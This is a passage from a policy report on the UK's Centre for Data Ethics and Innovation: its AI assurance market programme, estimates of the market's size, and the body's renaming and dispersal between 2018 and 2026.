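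The CDEI and its successor, the RTA, responded mostly by providing information. Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques to the AI Standards Hub* explains that the portfolio, launched in June 2023, was meant to address the gap in knowledge. It contains case studies of companies using methods such as bias audits and impact assessments. The law firm Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI* notes that the government does not endorse the case studies. A buyer can learn from them what a bias audit involves, but not which auditors are good.

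The RTA published an introduction to AI assurance in early 2024 and the recruitment guidance in March. The Fairness Innovation Challenge paid for new methods, awarding more than £500,000 to four teams working on bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education, according to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are publicly available.

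In November 2024 the RTA opened a consultation on AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool (Scottish AI Alliance, *DSIT launches 'Assuring the Future of AI' report and public consultation*, 2024). The tool draws on an international standard, an American risk framework and the EU's AI Act. It helps an organisation check how it manages AI, but does not test whether a particular system works.

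DSIT also planned an online platform to bring its guidance and tools together. Computer Weekly (2024) reported that it had launched that month, but DSIT said in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that it was still "seeking to develop" the platform. DSIT mentioned neither the platform nor AI Management Essentials in its roadmap the following September.

Little is known about how many organisations have used these products. DSIT's 2024 report promotes the guidance and the portfolio without giving user numbers. The nearest evidence comes from its survey of 1,347 business leaders, which measured awareness rather than use. Of these leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Fewer than half (44%) felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied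 with existing British regulations.

### How large is the market?

For DSIT's 2024 report, the consultancy Frontier Economics counted 524 firms in the British market, with about 12,600 employees working on assurance and an estimated £1.01bn in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use up. It estimated that the British market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

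Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Only 84 specialise in assurance, and these contributed £0.36bn of the total. A government study in 2023 had found just 17 specialists. Some of the increase is probably real, but a search for assurance firms is also likely to find more of them than a study of the whole AI sector.

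The specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce, leaving about 500 people at the other 215 firms. The CDEI had expected established professional services firms to be a major part of the market. Most of these are probably among the diversified firms, which would mean they had barely entered the market by 2024.

Official forecasts of the market's size in 2035 vary widely. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53bn if growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many obstacles remain. That would mean growth of about 18% a year from 2024.

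In September 2025 DSIT raised the figure to £18.8bn, if the country overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year. DSIT's roadmap gives no method for the estimate. Its foreword puts the potential at "over" £18.8bn, while the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) puts it at "as much as" that amount.

DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the GVA of Britain's entire AI sector at £11.8bn in 2024. The assurance market alone would have to exceed that size within eleven years. Until DSIT explains its calculation, the £18.8bn figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

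### The forecast falls due

The CDEI's five years end on 8 December 2026. It called its aim a "vision" and set no measure of success, but it did describe the problems that the country had to solve. DSIT's later findings show how far each had changed:

| Priority area | The CDEI's view in 2021 | DSIT's findings in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, mostly about reputation | Most buyers still want to protect their reputation |
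| Market | New, fragmented and focused on developers | Growing, but independent providers are a small part of it |
| Standards | Many projects, few of them suitable | Some standards exist, but few firms have adopted them |
| Professionalisation | No clear route | A preferred route, but no profession yet |
| Regulation | Promising work by a few regulators | Firms remain unsure how rules will apply |
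| Independent research | Weak links with industry | Few forums for joint research |

On this evidence the market is growing but is not yet effective. Even at Frontier's growth rate of 18% a year, it would be worth only about £1.4bn in 2026. The CDEI had spoken of "multiple billions" if it grew as the cyber security market had.

Quality is the most serious gap because the market's other growth is only worth having if the checks are good. No accredited body issues the existing certificates in AI assurance, so buyers have little way of judging them. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. A poor check may be worse than none if it persuades an employer to trust biased software.

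Providers also told DSIT that they struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, law and AI governance. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the department found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

The third gap is in access to information. Developers may refuse, for commercial reasons, to show an auditor their models or training data. The CDEI identified this problem in 2021, and four years later DSIT was still proposing to map what information auditors needed.

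### The consortium and the innovation fund

DSIT had promised its roadmap for independent assurance by the end of 2024 but published it in September 2025, after the government had dispersed the RTA's teams. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals because there were too few settled standards for the other two. Certifying a method too early could imply that experts agree on it when they do not, and the process might be too slow and expensive for small firms.

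DSIT gave the job of building an AI assurance profession to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation. The consortium launched in June 2026. In its first year, it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, help define the skills that assurance requires, and map the information that providers need from their customers. A professional register or certificate would come later.

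The AI Assurance Innovation Fund has £11m for new ways of checking AI, more than twenty times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded. DSIT said the first round would open in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated on 28 July, still says the fund "will issue" the money. Any resulting tools are therefore likely to arrive after the CDEI's five-year plan ends.

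DSIT wants the fund to address the risks of highly capable AI, while the CDEI in its early work was more concerned with ordinary software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers. New methods for testing the most advanced models may be of little use to an employer that wants to check a CV scorer.

### Demand without a legal duty

British law requires large companies to appoint an auditor. The CDEI modelled the structure of AI assurance on financial audit, but did not propose a similar general duty to have AI checked. It expected reputation, commercial pressure and existing regulation to create demand, but recognised that companies might buy only the checks that made them look good.

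Economic theory suggests why demand might stay too low. When an employer pays for a bias audit, much of the benefit goes to applicants, who pay nothing. Frontier Economics lists such "positive externalities" among four barriers in the market, along with unequal information, uncertainty about AI and poor coordination. Its proposed remedies include incentives to buy assurance. DSIT's 2025 actions deal almost entirely with supply, through skills, professional standards, access to information and new methods.

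Industry participants in the CDEI's 2022 research named the need to comply with regulation as a key reason to buy assurance, and expected the EU's AI Act to require some assurance. DSIT's 2024 report cites a study by a group of British regulators, which found that UK customers increasingly considered foreign laws when looking for assurance, including the EU's Act and New York's law on bias audits. Some of the demand that the government counts as a British success may therefore come from other countries' laws.

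Analysts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted Britain to create such duties itself. In a 2024 paper they called for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards, according to Smart Thinking's *Assuring growth*. They supported assurance partly on economic grounds, estimating that the market could generate over £18bn a year for the UK by 2030 (Social Market Foundation, *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year for the UK*).

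In 2021 the government presented assurance as a "market-based complement" to regulation. The CDEI argued that a market could adapt to different uses of AI more easily than a single set of rules could, and would let regulators concentrate on the riskiest cases. It also warned that a government that sets rules too early may make them too weak.

The government has some economic evidence for caution, but it does not settle this question. DSIT's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* includes an estimate, also by Frontier Economics, that a central AI regulator would reduce the UK's AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 by £3bn more than changes to existing sector rules would. The estimate compares two kinds of regulation, and an existing regulator could require assurance in its own sector without a new central body.

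The state of the market is a better reason to hesitate. If every employer had to buy a bias audit tomorrow, many would pay for checks of unknown quality, and some would treat the result as proof that their software was fair. But this supports phasing in a duty where suitable standards exist, rather than relying on voluntary demand indefinitely. Providers have less reason to invest in better checks if few customers have to buy them.

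The government could also create demand without legislation, because it buys AI itself. In 2024 DSIT planned to build AI Management Essentials into public procurement, so that suppliers would have a commercial reason to use it. The department left that plan out of its 2025 roadmap.

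## Independence, renaming and break-up, 2018 to 2026

By the time DSIT published that roadmap in September 2025, it had dispersed the staff who first proposed an assurance market. Because the CDEI never got the legal basis that ministers had promised in 2018, successive governments were able to give it a new job, close its advisory board, rename it and split it up between 2021 and 2025 without a vote in Parliament.

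### The promise of an Act

The CDEI was promised a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its powers. In the meantime it was an Expert Committee inside DCMS, led by an independent board but not a separate legal entity. Its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) describes this as a "pre-statutory phase". The CDEI planned to use the time to test its way of working and to advise the government on its permanent role.

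Roger Taylor, the chair, told MPs on 5 February 2019 that there was "not a lot of legislative time available at the moment", Research Professional News reported. He hoped to deal with the matter early in 2020.

An Act of Parliament would have made the biggest difference to the Centre's security. A minister can redirect or close a committee inside a department with an announcement, but generally needs Parliament's agreement to abolish a body created by an Act. An Act could also have given the Centre powers. In its strategy, the Centre said it would consider whether it needed "specific powers", but didn't name any. A power to demand information would have been an obvious candidate, since researchers had struggled to get answers from councils about their algorithms. Parliament could also have made the government's promise to answer the Centre's recommendations a legal duty. Without that duty,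 the Centre could do nothing when ministers replied late to the bias review.

The 2019 strategy, however, describes an adviser that might later acquire some powers, which is far from a watchdog. Some later accounts suggest a more ambitious plan. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the board "had once been poised to hold public sector bodies to account" for their use of algorithms.

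An Act would also not have freed the Centre from ministers altogether. Ofcom is accountable to Parliament, but DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) notes that the Secretary of State appoints Ofcom's chair and most of its non-executive board members. Under its terms of reference, the CDEI was expected to give independent and impartial advice, but also to consider how attractive Britain was to investors. When choosing projects, it considered how well they fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government.

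Some campaigners for better oversight of government data opposed the Act. In 2020 *Towards the new ICO*, a paper by medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, argued that ministers should restructure the CDEI first. The group wanted them to copy the Senior Data Governance Panel, which the Ministry of Justice was then setting up, and above all to add lay members, so that departments would get advice that went beyond "what a project team is willing to hear". It said the government should consider a different legal status only after the new structure had visibly worked, and expected that by then the change would be unnecessary.

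This was a good reason not to legislate at once, because an Act would have made a badly designed body harder to fix. The claim that a better structure would make an Act unnecessary is weaker, because the power to improve a committee's membership also lets ministers get rid of the members, as they did three years later.

### The new role of 2021

On 10 September 2021, about two months after Taylor's term ended, John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced in a written statement that the Centre would not get its promised statutory footing "at this time". It would also not report to Parliament separately from DCMS. The Centre was to concentrate on the government's current priorities, and its primary role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy". In practice this meant working with organisations to find out how to apply ideas such as transparency and accountability.

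Whittingdale said that an internal review of the Centre's first two years had shown a need for more active support for responsible innovation, and that the public consultation on the National Data Strategy had informed the decision. The statement did not set out the review's findings. He considered Expert Committee status "adequate" for the new role, and said Parliament could scrutinise the Centre as it did any other part of the department.

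The argument about status is sound if one accepts the new role, since a team that carries out ministers' policy needs little protection from them. But the Centre had also existed to tell ministers where their policy fell short, and Whittingdale did not explain who would do that now.

The new role did have advantages. The Centre was already running pilots with partners in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care, and this kind of work influenced practice more directly than a report could. The clearest example is its template for the register of algorithms.

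The board's role also changed. In 2019 the CDEI described itself as "led by an independent board of experts", but the advisory board that Whittingdale announced in 2021 was meant to "support" it. Edwina Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair while the government looked for a permanent one. Two years later the board again had an interim chair, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

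### The end of the advisory board

The board met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later. Whittingdale, who had announced its appointment, came to thank the members. According to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), the members praised the staff and then told the minister they were worried about how the Centre's work would continue to get support "amidst competing priorities on AI".

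Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, was the main competitor to the CDEI's other work. After the release of ChatGPT, the government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with a budget of £100m, more than twenty times the CDEI's 2021/22 budget, and it was preparing to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By September, CDEI staff were helping with the summit, leading work on the government's reply to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and designing the Manchester Prize, an annual £1m award for AI. Board members were concerned about the effect on the algorithmic transparency team and urged the CDEI to keep up the momentum of that team's work.

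The members also thought the word "safety" was ambiguous. CDEI staff explained that, for the summit and the taskforce, it referred to long-term risks from frontier AI. The board warned Whittingdale that this framing could be divisive and suggested that the government define the term. Lawrence told The Record that the emphasis on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, was "a misleading framing". Lawrence argued that even someone who accepted the idea still had to work out what regulation was needed now.

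A government can reasonably test frontier models for dangerous abilities and also keep track of the software that flags benefit claims for investigation. Doing both was difficult in 2023 because both jobs drew on the same few dozen people at the CDEI, and the summit had a deadline.

A former senior official at the Centre told The Record that ministers had lost interest well before this. Staff had at first assumed that the Centre would leave the department, either under an Act or as an arm's-length body. By the time the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the official said, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and the Office for AI was struggling too. A former board member was disappointed that the government had not promoted the transparency standard in its AI white paper. Both spoke anonymously and had reason to think well of the Centre's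 work, but the official minutes also show that the board feared for the Centre's resources, which supports an important part of their account.

DSIT replied that the members had fixed terms. The dates support this, since the government announced the board on 10 September 2021, when the Centre still belonged to DCMS, and closed it two years later, on 9 September 2023. The word "Sacks" in The Record's headline is therefore too strong. But fixed terms do not explain why the government neither renewed the members' appointments nor appointed anyone else. In 2021 it had kept several members of the previous board. The anonymous member had expected the board to continue and learned only around August that it would not. Lawrence had "strong suspicions", but said nobody discussed the decision with him beforehand.

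The government noted the closure on the board's web page without announcing it or alerting subscribers. In a blog post on 26 September, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), the Centre thanked the members and said it would continue to seek outside views "in an agile way". DSIT told The Record that it was drawing on a broader group of experts, including former members. Officials would contact one of them when a project needed advice.

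Such a pool can offer more specialised knowledge than eight people can, but its members answer the questions officials put to them. A board meets regularly, keeps public minutes and can raise subjects nobody asked about, as the Centre's board members did when they warned Whittingdale about the summit. The government had also appointed the board through the standard public appointments process, which the anonymous member thought had helped make the Centre independent.

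Marion Oswald, a departing board member, wrote in the farewell post that she looked forward to the Centre "retaining its distinct identity" despite the board's "disbanding". The government renamed the Centre less than five months later.

### A new name

The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024, the day the government published its response to the consultation on AI regulation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools and techniques for adopting AI responsibly. UKAuthority reported that the department dropped the name of the Office for AI at the same time.

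In March 2024 an MP asked whether the renamed unit would get an advisory board. The minister replied that the government would not appoint one, that the unit was a directorate of DSIT, and that it worked with a range of experts, including former board members (Lopez, 2024, *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*).

The official position is that the renaming did not change the remit. Murray (2025) repeated this in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* in October 2025, while acknowledging that the body's functions had evolved between 2018 and 2025. The evidence mostly supports Murray. In its farewell to its board in September 2023, the Centre already described its work as developing tools to give organisations confidence that AI would work as they expected, and the notice of the renaming used almost the same words. The Centre had lost the prospect of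 an Act in 2021 and its board in 2023. By February 2024, the new name described fairly accurately a team that helped organisations put government policy into practice.

The name "Responsible Technology Adoption Unit" poorly described the body that ministers had set up in 2018. Under its original terms of reference, the Centre was to look for gaps in regulation and recommend new law where necessary, and "adoption" covers little of that. The word also implies that an organisation will use the technology and only has to decide how. A unit with that name could still advise a department against buying a system, but outsiders had less reason to expect it to.

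### The dispersal of January 2025

In July 2024 the new Labour government brought the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for public services, into an enlarged Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The RTA now shared a department with several other teams working on the public sector's use of AI. On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT had divided its work and staff among three teams:

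- GDS took the public sector work, which covered the responsible use of AI and data, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies (methods for analysing data without exposing the people they describe).
- The new AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize.
- The Digital Inclusion team took the researchers who studied public attitudes.

The stated aim was to put specialists close to the people driving the adoption of AI. This made sense for the register of algorithms, because the staff who wrote the standard joined the central team that oversees departments' digital work. But the break-up left no single team covering both public and private uses of AI. In 2019 the CDEI had considered its cross-sector view one of its main strengths, because it could apply lessons from one sector to another.

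The unit was fairly small when DSIT broke it up. The CDEI reported 46 staff in 2021. By the end of March 2023 it had 29.9 full-time equivalent staff, according to an answer Murray gave in October 2025. In early March 2024 Lopez counted 31 people in post and eight vacancies the unit was trying to fill, and at the end of that month it had 32.9 full-time equivalents. The 2021 figure may be a headcount, but part-time working is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

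The number of people still doing this work is unknown because two of Murray's answers conflict. On 20 October 2025, Murray repeated the list from January in *Innovation* (Murray, 2025), including the transfer of the public sector work to GDS. In another answer the next day, Murray said the unit "does not sit within the Government Digital Service", its functions had "no direct equivalence" with those of GDS, and they had gone to "other DSIT policy teams". The second question asked for staff numbers in equivalent functions, but Murray gave none.

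The two answers could both be true on a narrow reading, since the unit as a whole never joined GDS and perhaps no team there does exactly what one of the unit's teams did. But an MP who read only the second answer would wrongly conclude that GDS had inherited nothing, when it took over the register of algorithms. The answer of 20 October is more reliable, and it agrees with the unit's own announcement.

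### A new panel of outside experts

When the RTA announced its dispersal, it promised that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. GDS did so, but slowly. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) invited expressions of interest in July 2025, and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, almost two and a half years after the CDEI's board closed.

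The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, and fourteen other external members, including Neil Lawrence, the last chair of the CDEI's board. The others include the founder of the parents' website Mumsnet, the chief executive of Girlguiding, a policy lead from the Trades Union Congress and a representative of local government. The membership is closer to the breadth medConfidential asked for in 2020, although most members are senior professionals rather than lay people.

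The panel deals only with AI in the public sector, a narrower subject than the old board's. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026) report that members spent the first meeting on priorities and working methods, and heard from Murray and the Government Chief AI Officer. Unlike the last minutes of the CDEI's board, they record no criticism, but members had little to criticise at a first meeting.

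After the second meeting, Tennison (2026) gave more detail in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. The panel had begun to advise the teams behind Gov Voice, a reusable AI service for government, and behind programmes exploring AI tutors for schoolchildren. It had also seen how hard it is to test chatbots that answer questions from the public. Even if a model can look up official material before it replies, many public bodies have no collection of well-answered questions to check its replies against. Tennison thought that a warning not to rely on the answer might arguably be enough for a private company, but that wrong advice from a public body could harm people who followed it and weaken trust in public services.

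Tennison acknowledged that the panel is a pilot, is "not a governance body" and cannot vouch for whether public bodies use AI responsibly. It plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term. Like the CDEI's board, it has no statutory basis, so its future depends on whether ministers find it useful.

### After the break-up of DSIT

The panel had met twice when the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, the department it advised. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July 2026, lists the departments that took over DSIT's responsibilities. GDS went to DCMS, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took on AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Much of the remaining work on science and technology went to an enlarged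 business department.

The register of algorithms has therefore returned to DCMS, the department where the CDEI began. DCMS's management chart for September 2026 includes GDS, the Government Chief AI Officer and the Government Chief Data Officer. Within GDS, the Responsible Data and AI Team now covers the RTA's old subject. GDS's *Guidance for AI adoption* names the team as the contact for its work on data and AI ethics. The chart also places Digital Inclusion and Skills in DCMS. If the researchers on public attitudes stayed with the digital inclusion team they joined in 2025, they are back in DCMS too.

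The division of labour is less clear than it looks on the chart. The Cabinet Office now leads on the adoption of AI across the civil service, while GDS, in DCMS, runs the register meant to show the public what departments have adopted. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that scrutinised DSIT, warned that the changes risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas". According to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, she then wrote to the three secretaries of state because ministers had yet to confirm what the redistribution meant in practice. The UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that the committee took evidence on the changes on 15 September. One of the six witnesses was Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute, who also sits on the GDS panel.

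AI assurance is the hardest part of the old unit to trace. The fact sheet mentions neither AI assurance nor the AI Opportunities Unit, which is also missing from DCMS's chart. The chart lists a "Digital Strategy and Assurance" team within GDS but does not link it to the AI assurance market. The work most likely went to the Cabinet Office, because it took over AI strategy, but it could also have gone to the business department, whose brief includes support for new industries.
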